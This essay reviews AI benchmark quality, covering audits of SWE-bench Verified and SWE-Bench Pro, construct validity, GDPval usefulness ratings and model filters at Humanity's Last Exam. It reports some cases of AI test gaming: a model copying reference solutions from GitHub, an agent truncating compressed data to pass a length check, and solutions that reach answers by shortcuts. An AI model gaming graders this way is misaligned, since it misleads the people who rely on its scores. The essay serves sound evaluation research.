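For about a year and a half, AI companies routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores with new models. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 items that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

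They found material faults in 82 of the 138 items (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests were "narrow", meaning that they enforced details of one particular implementation. For example, one issue was a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to use type hints (notes in the code on what kind of value a variable holds). The maintainers' fix happened to add a function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name, although the name isn't in the issue. An agent that gets the diagrams right can therefore fail, before the tests check any diagrams, because it gave its function a different name.

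In another 26 items, the tests were "wide", meaning they checked for functionality the issue didn't describe. One sympy issue reported that nthroot_mod, a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic, missed the root zero in certain cases. The maintainers had fixed this together with two other issues, and their tests covered all three. Models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven items had various other problems.

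The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified items that OpenAI chose because o3, a strong model, kept failing them, and unfair tests are one reason a strong model fails. If the other 362 items were all sound, the rate for the full set would be 82 out of 500, or 16%. The true rate is probably higher, since an item that o3 solved consistently can still have tests that accept incorrect solutions.

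Even 16% is well above an earlier estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, which was confident that 5% to 10% of the items were flawed. It reasoned that project maintainers had vetted every fix and that three annotators had then checked every item. But maintainers judge whether a fix is good enough for their project, not whether somebody who had read only the issue could have passed the tests, so their approval is little evidence that an item is fair.

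Some successes also pointed to underspecified tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It had evidently learned this in training and used it to fill the gap in the instructions. An underspecified task therefore favors models that have already seen the answer, so a high pass rate doesn't prove that a task is fair.

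OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was supposed to solve the problem of missing requirements. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and people added to each issue a list of requirements and a description of the necessary interfaces. The best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes a similar audit of these tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times inside its code repository, and then a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all 731). In the second, five software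 engineers reviewed each task, and they found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made in February.

It sorted the faults into four main types:

- *overly strict tests*, which enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify (the "narrow" tests of the earlier audit)
- *underspecified prompts*, which omit requirements that the tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer (formerly "wide" tests)
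- *low-coverage tests*, which let an incomplete solution pass
- *misleading prompts*, which point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests

OpenAI used to blame the test for this mismatch, calling the problem "wide tests", and now blames the prompt, calling it "underspecified prompts". Both descriptions are fair, because either removing the extra check or adding the missing requirement would fix the mismatch.

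With 30% of the tasks broken, a model that passed only the sound ones could score about 70% at most. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed roughly a third of the broken tasks or more. Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses and memory may explain more. Some models looked up the answer. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

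That team, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, published a repaired version of the benchmark in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which makes 480 in total, or 66%. This is a count of changes, and it would be wrong to conclude that two thirds of the tasks were unfair. About half of the 480 had faults in the machinery of grading, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests when only a few were relevant. The mismatches between instructions and tests came to 190 tasks:

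| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something unstated | 119 | 22 | 19% |
| Tests check too little, or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | 5% |
| Instructions contradict tests | 10 | 5 | 2% |

Together these make 26%, close to OpenAI's estimate of 30%, although the two teams used different methods and categories. Most of the 119 repairs added a short detail to the instructions, such as an exact value or the order of a list. On the 642 remaining tasks, the best system, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code agent, now scores 99.4%.

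### Why reviewers missed these faults

OpenAI's guidance specifically warned the 2024 reviewers about tests that rely on a new function name or error message missing from the issue. The item with get_annotation still passed, so none of its three reviewers can have given it a severe label. Reviewers saw the maintainers' solution alongside the tests, and the name get_annotation probably looks natural there because the solution defines it and the tests use it. To see the problem, a reviewer has to imagine a different solution that is just as good.

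Strong agents supply such solutions. Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in two ways. An AI agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed what it flagged. Separately, four combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, and a language model judged whether each failure was the fault of the solver or of the task. Reading alone flagged 161 tasks, and the attempts flagged 54, including 39 that reading had not flagged.

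One of their examples is a task to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application stored as "Sample.app" whose name fields are unreadable, and it expects the answer "Sample". The original instructions said to keep names exactly as returned and trim only whitespace. Two of the agent combinations followed them faithfully, reported "Sample.app" and failed. No system had passed this task before the instructions said to remove the suffix. With that change, all five systems in a comparison passed.

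Testing weaker models would never have revealed this. When the best system solves only a third of a benchmark, as GPT-4o did in 2024, nobody is surprised enough by another failure to investigate it. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Most of these flaws would have been difficult to notice earlier because agents didn't get far enough to reach them.

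A reviewer of new proposals can apply this by running a strong agent on each task and reading the responses that the grader rejects. But approval can never be final, because newer agents will find new solutions. For published scores, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) concludes that there should be "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results and a list of the hidden requirements that the tests assume.

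### Tests that check less than the instructions ask

To find undeserved passes, someone has to examine the responses that passed. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system for this. A language model reads the instructions and a response that passed, then writes new tests for requirements the response may have missed. A new test counts only if the reference solution passes it and a second model agrees that the instructions require the behaviour being tested. If the response fails such a test, the system overturns its pass.

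They applied it to 4,487 passing responses by frontier models on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and overturned 1,545 of them (34%). This cut the overall pass rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Some of the overturned responses had missed an unusual case, and others had gamed the test. In one task, the agent's program had to produce compressed data, but the official tests checked only the data's length. The agent cut a byte off the end to make the data shorter, which passed the tests but ruined the file.

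The 34% figure depends on language models' judgement of what the instructions require, and a strict enough reader can find some violation in most software. Still, each overturned pass comes with a test that anyone can rerun, so the claim is easy to dispute case by case.

Dan and colleagues found similar gaps. One task was to add a cache, which keeps data for quick reuse. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would pass. They discarded 33 tasks with such faults because their engineers had agreed not to write new tests. A contributor whose task is still under review doesn't have that restriction and can add the missing checks.

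### Instructions that say too much

An easy way to make instructions match a grader is to copy the grader's checks into the instructions. If the issue in the scikit-learn item included the exact warning text, the item would be fair, but it would lose most of its content because the agent would no longer have to work out what to do about the useless setting.

Overspecified instructions dictate the method or give away part of the solution. The instructions for one SWE-Bench Pro task identified the function and the block of code within it to change. The repaired instructions state only which error the application should report when decryption fails. Dan and colleagues required their engineers to include in the instructions every behaviour that the hidden tests check, but not how the reference solution achieves it.

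Bercovich sees the same fault in command-line tasks for agents, where contributors list the steps to follow instead of describing the end result. Each extra sentence can also introduce an ambiguity or a detail that the tests don't check. When a task has a full page of precise requirements, an AI has usually written them and nobody has checked them, so the instructions can be clear but wrong. Bercovich would restrict the method only to prevent cheating.

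In *Between Spoilers and Guesswork*, Liu, Lipka and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such additions. Using 68 items from SWE-Bench Pro, they varied what they told the model DeepSeek V4 Flash about the functions and other named parts that the tests rely on.

| Added to the issue | Solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Names | 22% |
| Names, types, file locations and signatures (a function's inputs and outputs) | 29% |
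| Names and descriptions of behaviour | 43% |
| All of the above | 72% |

They recommend giving the names, types, locations and signatures but leaving out the descriptions, which tend to reveal how the solution works. The general pattern is believable, but the numbers are shaky because the model had only one attempt at each item. In another of their experiments, the same model reached just 28% with hints that had nominally the same content as the last row but a different format.

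The recommendation also conflicts with the rule that Dan and colleagues used. Adding a signature would fix the get_annotation item, which was missing a name, but not the "Sample.app" item, which was missing a behaviour. Leaving out all descriptions of behaviour would keep the "Sample.app" task unfair, so the better rule is to state everything the tests check and nothing else.

### What a solver can be expected to infer

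No instructions can state every assumption. Bercovich recalls a judge model that flagged a task as underspecified because a test assumed that people are less than three metres tall. An engineer would find that objection silly, and accepting every objection like it would make the instructions endless.

For the cases in between, Liu and colleagues have a useful scale that rates how hard information is to recover without the reference solution: 0 if it is in the issue, 1 if the solver can find it in the code repository, 2 if convention narrows the choice, and 3 if whoever wrote the solution chose it freely. The input that crashes kernS is clearly a 0. The wording of the scikit-learn warning is about as clearly a 3, and get_annotation is probably a 3 too. The instructions have to include anything rated 3 that the tests check. They can leave out information rated 0 or 1, since finding it is part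 of the work.

Nobody can judge a coding task from its text alone, because nearby code often resolves what looks like an ambiguity in the prompt. OpenAI gave its investigator agents access to the repositories for this reason.

Disputes arise at Level 2, when a reviewer says that something is missing and the contributor replies that it is standard in the field. Bercovich suggests that the contributor cite an authoritative source, much as Wikipedia editors do. Adding the disputed information to the instructions and rerunning the agents can also settle the matter. If a very hard task becomes very easy, it was testing knowledge of one fact. Bercovich also suggests a trial run with much more guidance, including the method itself. If the agent still fails, the problem is probably in the grader.

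Other solvers' attempts also help show whether the instructions match the grading. In one task that Yao and colleagues discuss, the user gives the name of an output file after a colon, but the instructions don't cover file names that themselves contain a colon. The reference solution handles such names, but many of the models' solutions don't. The team counts this as a defect of the prompt and doesn't penalise the models. That seems right here, although models can all miss a case that a careful engineer would catch.

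When the instructions are missing something, a reviewer can ask for clearer instructions or a more tolerant grader. Bercovich accepts both and finds the instructions easier to change. Dan and colleagues left the tests unchanged, with one small exception, arguing that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Rewriting the instructions changes that too, so their argument isn't decisive. But a fixed set of tests makes old and new results easier to compare.

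Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer to change the grader. They argue that grading against one reference solution is fair only if the instructions leave no real choice about how to build it, which is rare in real programming work. They want tests that accept solutions built in many different ways. If a benchmark keeps a single reference solution, they want it to state which of that solution's behaviours are required and which are incidental. Writing this statement takes little work for a new proposal. The contributor of the pyreverse task would have had to say whether get_annotation was required or incidental, and either answer would have exposed the problem.

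## Usefulness: whether success reflects a skill people need

A task can have a definite answer and a fair grader and still measure something nobody needs. A task is useful if success on it is evidence of a skill that people need outside the benchmark. Reviewers who rate usefulness may be rating any of three claims:

- *Realism*: someone does this work.
- *Importance*: it matters whether they do it well.
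- *Inference*: a model that succeeds here will probably succeed at similar work.

Suppose a contributor proposes a task in which the model turns twelve receipts into an expense report. The task is realistic, since bookkeepers do this all the time, and moderately important, since mistakes cost the company a little money. But if all twelve receipts are clean, typed and in one currency, a model that succeeds may still fail on faded ones, so success is weak evidence that it can do the bookkeeper's job. A single usefulness score of 4 out of 5 would hide that problem.

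### Construct validity

Inferring a skill from success on a task raises an old question in psychology. Psychologists wanted to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, so they had to ask whether a test measures what its designers say it measures. They call this construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to language models. A benchmark has high construct validity if its scores are good evidence for claims about the ability it is supposed to measure.

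Construct validity has several aspects. Face validity is whether a test looks right at first sight, ecological validity is how relevant it is to real settings, and predictive validity is whether it predicts later performance. A reviewer who reads a proposal can judge its face validity and, with experience of the job, some of its ecological validity, but needs data to judge its predictive validity.

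SWE-bench Verified uses bug reports from real software projects, but passing its tests can be poor evidence that a fix is ready to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI models, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing fixes, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency. Some fixes were badly written, some broke other code and some didn't solve the reported problem. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so current agents might do better.

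An artificial task can be useful if success on it predicts success at work people need done. GPQA Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, which resemble few people's jobs, but it ranks models in nearly the same order as *TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark for workplace assistants. The correlation between the two is above 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. TRUEBench's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' responses, is only 0.74. Someone choosing a workplace assistant could therefore learn more from GPQA Diamond than from Chatbot Arena, if TRUEBench is a good guide to workplace performance.

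Few benchmark designers check any of this. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used constructed tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
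| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 53.4% figure is generous, because the evidence could be as little as a statement that the tasks came from real work. Abilities whose meaning is disputed, such as harmlessness, accounted for 47.8% of the definitions. The review excludes the agent tasks of 2025 and 2026 and benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, so complete real-world tasks are probably more common now.

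### How projects have rated usefulness

An early experiment left the judgement to the general public. Bagrow (2018), in *Crowd ideation of supervised learning problems*, paid 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, $3 each to propose a prediction problem. Each problem had one target question and four input questions, and a program would later try to predict people's answers to the target from their answers to the inputs. One worker proposed predicting whether people have a good doctor from their weight, their blood pressure and how often they had been to the doctor or had a physical.

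Other workers then rated the 50 problems on two criteria. For importance, 239 workers saw two problems at a time and picked the more important one, using their own idea of what "important" meant. An algorithm turned their roughly 2,000 choices into a ranking. For learnability, 83 workers estimated on a five-point scale how many people would answer "true" to true-or-false target questions. Bagrow ranked a problem higher the closer its average estimate was to the middle of the scale, because a program has little to learn from a question that nearly everyone answers the same way, such as whether running and a good diet are healthy.

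Bagrow collected about 200 sets of answers for each of the ten problems rated most important and the five rated most learnable. Programs trained on the data made significantly better predictions than programs trained on shuffled data for at least two of the ten important problems and four of the five learnable ones. These results can confirm or refute the learnability ratings, which were predictions. They don't necessarily mean the importance raters were wrong, because those raters stated only a preference, and a question can be important even if everyone answers it the same way.

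A single example question can shift such preferences. In a follow-up trial, Bagrow collected 90 new problems and showed some contributors an example in their instructions. Problems from those who saw a question about life savings had an average importance rating of 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.09 for those who saw no example. The average for those who saw a question about obesity was 3.16, not significantly different from the average with no example.

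METR's *Desiderata*, a guide for people who propose agent tasks, ties usefulness to METR's purpose of finding out whether an agent could be dangerous. Ideally, it should be scary if an agent succeeds at a task or comforting if it fails. This is easier to rate than usefulness in general because the criterion specifies what the result should help establish, so a reviewer can ask what they would believe after seeing the result.

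The guide also calls for natural tasks in which much of the difficulty comes from mundane problems, such as a broken Python installation, messy data or unhelpful search results. It suggests replacing a test from the International Mathematical Olympiad with a difficult bug that the contributor found in a personal project.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) probably contains the largest set of usefulness ratings by professionals. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, law and real estate. The contributors had an average of 14 years of experience and based the tasks on their own work. Experts in each occupation rated the tasks from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including how representative they were of the job.

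| | 220 public tasks | All 1,320 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness, mean | 4.50 | 4.43 |
| Representativeness, lowest | 2 | 1 |
| Overall quality, mean | 4.47 | 4.55 |
| Difficulty, mean | 3.32 | 3.20 |
| Hours to complete, median | 5 | 4 |
| Dollar value, median | $175 | $147 |

The high ratings for representativeness suggest that the tasks are realistic, but they aren't independent evidence. Every task had at least three reviews, including one on representativeness, and contributors revised their tasks in response. Most reviewers also came from the same pool of experts as the contributors. At least half of the tasks got the top rating, so the scale does little to separate good tasks from excellent ones.

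A task's dollar value is one measure of its importance. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the time a task takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. This measures the cost of the work, which can be very different from the harm caused by doing it badly. By this measure, a nurse's two-minute check of a drug dose is worth a dollar or two. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's unsuccessful responses judged about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of cost savings leave out such mistakes.

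GDPval's prompts contain all the context a task needs, whereas people at work often have to find out what the task is. In a side experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, and GPT-5 did worse. Its score on the full prompts therefore overstates how well it would do for a manager who writes only a brief request.

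### The dispute over artificial tasks

Bercovich wants a professional to recognise the task as their job, and lists "too synthetic" as a warning sign. The best argument for this view is METR's point about mundane difficulties. Real work is full of obstacles that nobody would think to put in a puzzle, and an agent that can't get past them is of little use.

But a task can be useful even if no professional would recognise it as part of their job. An eye chart, for example, is a good guide to whether someone can read a road sign. METR's guide has a similar example. A contributor might want to test whether an agent can remove the training that makes a model refuse to help with crimes. Many agents would decline, so the test wouldn't measure their ability. METR instead uses a model that refuses to talk about mathematics, which the agent has to retrain until it can complete a basic maths test. This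 takes much the same skill as the original task.

Nor is recognition sufficient, as the rejected fixes from SWE-bench Verified show. Any maintainer would recognise those bug reports as part of their job.

People who defend artificial tasks make three main arguments. One is that an artificial task can isolate a single ability. A real task needs many abilities at once, so a failure could have many causes. Bean and colleagues advise designers to measure only the ability in question. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems meant to test reasoning, they would let models give the answer as an expression for the grader to calculate, so that arithmetic errors don't count as failures of reasoning.

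A model may have the separate skills a job requires and still be unable to do the whole job. *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with office tasks, using a method that rewrites an agent's working notes after feedback. The agent received feedback only on tasks with a single type of file (presentations, documents or spreadsheets). Its average score rose by 4.90 points out of 100 on new tasks of these kinds, but by only 0.03 on tasks that combined several types, such as a report that has to agree with a workbook. These results come from a single run of the method, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement on single files apparently did not carry over to the combined work.

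Isolating a skill can also remove what makes the real work hard. Bean and colleagues point out that the AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A high score therefore doesn't predict how well a model will handle awkward numbers.

The second argument is that models can't have memorised a newly invented task. METR's guide advises against asking an agent to write a Python interpreter, since models have probably seen the existing one's code, and suggests an interpreter for a new and obscure programming language instead. METR values realism elsewhere in the guide, but gives up some of it here so that memory won't help.

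GSM8K is also a counterexample to this argument. People wrote its problems specially for the benchmark, yet models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because they had seen the originals in training. The protection comes from keeping a task unpublished, so an unpublished bug from someone's own project is just as safe as a task in an invented language. The one advantage of artificial tasks here is that a program can keep generating new ones.

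The third argument is that artificial tasks allow exact grading. OpenAI attributes many of the mismatches between bug reports and tests in its coding audits to developers having written both for each other, often during long discussions. A puzzle designer can make the instructions and the grader match from the start.

But a designer can also build an assumption into a task that nobody else shares. Bercovich compares this to inventing a cipher that looks simple but is impossible to solve because only its inventor knows the answer. The grader is exact, but we learn nothing about the model when it fails.

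Realism is therefore good evidence that success reflects a skill people need, but it isn't enough to establish this. It seems reasonable to give a task from real work the benefit of the doubt if the contributor says what the benchmark version leaves out, such as talking to the client. The contributor of an artificial task should have to name real work that needs the same skill and explain why success would carry over. The task involving the mathematics-refusing model would easily meet this requirement, though most riddles wouldn't.

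### Why the rating depends on who gives it

Two raters can disagree about a task's usefulness without either being wrong, because people need different things. The tasks METR wants include research for targeted phishing emails. Such a task is very useful to METR, because a model's success would be alarming, but almost worthless to a company that wants an assistant for its accounts department. Whether a task is well posed is easier to settle, since two chemists will usually agree on whether a chemistry question has a single answer, and a trial run can show whether a grader rejects a valid solution.

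Reviewers' knowledge of the field also matters. Bercovich warns that specialised-sounding work can fool an outside reviewer into thinking a task is good. But experts miss things too. OpenAI selected GDPval's contributors partly for their record of promotion and management responsibility, then recruited most of the reviewers from among them. Senior people may well agree with each other about what an occupation involves, while a junior colleague who spends the day on other work would give the same tasks a 3.

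Even people with the same job disagree about concrete pieces of work. METR's maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, without knowing which fixes were human. They accepted only 68%. On average, they judged these fixes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so their disagreement with the earlier decisions was mostly about finishing touches. Some of the gap may also have arisen because the maintainers couldn't run their usual automated checks. Experts who differ this much about finished code in their own projects are unlikely to agree more about something as vague as usefulness.

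Narrower questions would help, such as "When did you last do this?", "Who would pay for it?" and "What happens if it goes wrong?" These have factual answers that a second reviewer can check.

### Evidence that could replace opinion

Raters can use public statistics to judge how important a skill is. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to American occupations. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. By their estimate, 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks involved management. For legal work, the figures were 70% and 0.3%.

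Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance largely to how easy programming tasks are to specify and check. A reviewer who rates one proposal at a time can't see the imbalance. Each new coding task may be important in itself and still add little to a benchmark that already has hundreds of them. But the number of people in an occupation is only a rough guide to its importance, since software affects almost every other kind of work.

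Comparing scores across benchmarks can help show whether success reflects a skill people need. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) had a language model play workers in various occupations and write requests they might make. Ten models' scores on these invented tasks had an average correlation of 0.67 with their GDPval scores for the same occupations. The invented tasks cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with an estimated $500,000 or more for GDPval's. Wan and colleagues consider GDPval's tasks better, partly because they call for finished products such as a legal brief. Even so, scores on the cheaper tasks provided much of the same information, although ten models is a small sample.

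Such correlations are hard to interpret because strong models tend to do well on everything. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, four of which, including GDPval and Terminal-Bench, are meant to reflect paid or practical work. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these four from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. By a criterion Zhu set in advance, the four benchmarks didn't measure a distinct ability. Because the eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, the result doesn't show how well academic tests alone would have predicted these scores.

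A high correlation with work could therefore mean only that a benchmark measures general strength, as dozens of others do, so it is more informative to ask what the benchmark predicts beyond that. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) examines this for tests of common sense by relating models' scores to their performance on other language tasks, while controlling for model size, model family and results on unrelated benchmarks. False Beliefs and TRIP were the most consistent predictors. Revised versions of older benchmarks predicted performance hardly any better than the originals, which suggests that cleaning up a benchmark's tasks doesn't necessarily make it more useful.

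The most direct evidence would be results at work. An American export directive created a natural experiment in June 2026 by cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 of these developers on GitHub, with 8,908 users of Opus 4.8 as a control group. The share of their code changes merged within a week was 1.4 points higher with Fable 5 (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary upgrades to higher-scoring models, the share fell by 0.9 points, and neither difference was statistically significant.

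SWE-Bench Pro may still measure something useful. More than 90% of the developers' changes were already getting merged before Fable 5 came out, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, developers had merged 95% of the changes themselves, which shows only that they were satisfied with their own work. Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents jobs that the older model can already do. If that is right, the benchmark's weakness may be that these developers seldom need the skill it measures, rather than that it fails to measure a real skill.

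Better outcome measures would be whether someone else accepts the work, how long it takes and how much of it needs fixing later. These are expensive to collect and aren't available when a reviewer rates a new proposal. But a project that keeps its reviewers' ratings could later check whether results on the highly rated tasks predicted performance at work better than results on the rest.

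## Triviality: whether a task is too easy, or hard for the wrong reasons

Even a task taken from somebody's job is useless for comparing models if they all pass it or all fail it. If they all fail, the task may also be broken. A reviewer therefore has to check that a task is hard enough and find out what makes it hard.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, require that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. This rule excludes trivial tasks, which an agent can pass with little or none of that ability, and tasks that are hard for the wrong reasons, which an agent can fail despite having it.

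### Four kinds of triviality

The word "trivial" covers at least four different faults, and a task can have one without the others.

| Why the task is trivial | Example | Why it may still be hard | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| People find it easy | Count the mugs in a photo that have no steam rising from them | Strong models sometimes miscount | Give it to a few people who haven't seen it |
| Current models solve it | A problem from the world finals of a programming contest | Few programmers could solve it | Run named models on it several times |
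| A search or memory supplies the answer | The attendance at a minor football match in 1934 | Nobody could work it out | Compare a model's answers with and without web search |
| A response that does no work passes | A customer's request to change a ticket that the airline doesn't allow anyone to change | An honest agent has to find the booking and apply the fare rules | Submit an empty response, or the same answer every time |

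A task that is easy for people is flawed only if the benchmark is meant to test something people find hard. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, deliberately collected 544 prompts that people find easy and arranged them in families of four. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. Given four attempts per family, they succeeded at least once in every family, but all four times in only 85.8% of families on average. Much of this drop is due to chance, since a model that is right 97% of the time and fails at random would succeed four times in a row only 89% of the time. The benchmark is still informative, because an assistant that misreads one picture in thirty is a nuisance. Phan and colleagues also allowed some easy questions into Humanity's Last Exam, where reviewers could accept a question below graduate level as long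 as models failed it.

One attempt is not enough to find out whether current models can solve a task. If a model's true pass rate is p, the chance that it fails n independent attempts in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that passes 45% of the time will fail five times in a row about 5% of the time, so five failures don't rule out a pass rate of 45%. By the same standard, 33 failures in a row don't rule out a pass rate of about 9%. Bercovich runs trials in batches of five, which is enough to see how agents fail but not to show that they can't succeed.

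To find questions that a search would answer, Phan and colleagues compared models with and without search tools. If a model got a question right only with search, a person reviewed the question and removed it if the answer was easy to find online. Models scored about the same before and after these removals. The comparison can't detect memorized answers, because a model that has memorized an answer can give it with or without search. Testing each question on models before accepting it catches answers those models have memorized, but later models may learn the answers from the published benchmark. This is one reason Phan and colleagues keep a second set of questions private.

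Checking whether a response that does no work can pass takes the least effort of the four checks, but designers of well-known benchmarks have skipped it. τ-bench tests agents on customer-service tasks, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, so the agent must recognise this and refuse. Its grader could not distinguish a refusal from an empty response. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. Without that comparison, readers would have taken the 35% as evidence of some skill at handling bookings.

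A program can also pass a test by always giving the same answer. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that a test of ReLU code with only negative inputs is uninformative, because a program that always outputs zero would pass.

None of the four checks would catch a model that gets the right answer by skipping the reasoning. For *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), experts with doctorates examined 300 solutions by three strong models to problems from Humanity's Last Exam and several other science and mathematics benchmarks. They judged that 35% of the solutions took a shortcut, ranging from 27% in physics to 46% in mathematics. Only one expert labelled each solution, so these rates are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a question can be very hard for people, unsearchable and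 unsolved by older models, yet not require the reasoning it was written to test. The remedy is to read some of the solutions that reach the right answer. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to do this before submitting a question, and to change the question if a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning.

### The model filter at Humanity's Last Exam

Some projects use a model filter, accepting a proposal only if current models fail it. For Humanity's Last Exam, four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) attempted each question, and o1-mini and o1-preview also attempted those without images. GPT-4o then compared their answers with the contributor's. A short-answer question passed the filter only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could pass if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

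| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to submit a question | over 70,000 | |
| Questions that the models failed | about 13,000 | 19% |
| Questions in the public benchmark | 2,500 | 19% |

Contributors could revise a question and try again, so there were probably fewer than 70,000 different questions. At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished benchmark and o1 scored 8.0%, although the filter had tested questions on both models. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers and to guessing. A question that a model answers correctly one time in ten will usually pass a filter that tests the model only once.

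The filter saves reviewers from reading tens of thousands of easy questions. But it counts a model's answer as a failure whenever it differs from the contributor's, even if the contributor is wrong. Suppose 5% of the proposed questions have a wrong answer key. Suppose also that the filter passes 95% of those questions, because models only occasionally make the same mistake as the contributor, and 15% of the sound questions, because models can solve the rest. A quarter of the questions that pass would then have a wrong answer key.

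| | Proposed | Passed by the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | 50 | 47.5 |
| Sound | 950 | 142.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 |
| Share with a wrong key | 5% | 25% |

The filter raises the share of wrong questions from one in twenty to one in four. In general, if a share d of proposals is defective and the filter passes a share a of the defective ones and b of the sound ones, the defective share of what passes is da / (da + (1 − d)b).

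These rates are illustrative, but the filter raises the share of defective questions whenever models fail them more often than sound ones. The effect gets worse as models improve. If they could solve 95% of the sound questions, only 47.5 sound ones would pass the filter, and half of the surviving questions would have a wrong key. The same reasoning applies to a question with a missing number, or to an agent task whose tests reject good solutions.

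Human review after the filter is meant to remove bad questions, but reviews for Humanity's Last Exam took an estimated three to five minutes each, and reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if doing so would take more than five. In that time, a reviewer can notice a vague question but can seldom find an error in a graduate-level derivation. In the example above, if reviewers caught half of the wrong answer keys and rejected nothing else, 14% of the questions would still have wrong keys.

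A benchmark team can also use this effect to find errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models reason about statistics, took 73 multiple-choice questions from existing exams and rechecked each one that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong answer keys, both in a set of 25 questions from a high-school exam. The other rechecked questions were mostly hard or depended on an image. A filter that accepts whatever models fail would have favoured the two questions with wrong keys, but a reviewer who rechecks the failures can correct them.

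### How many of the exam's answers are wrong

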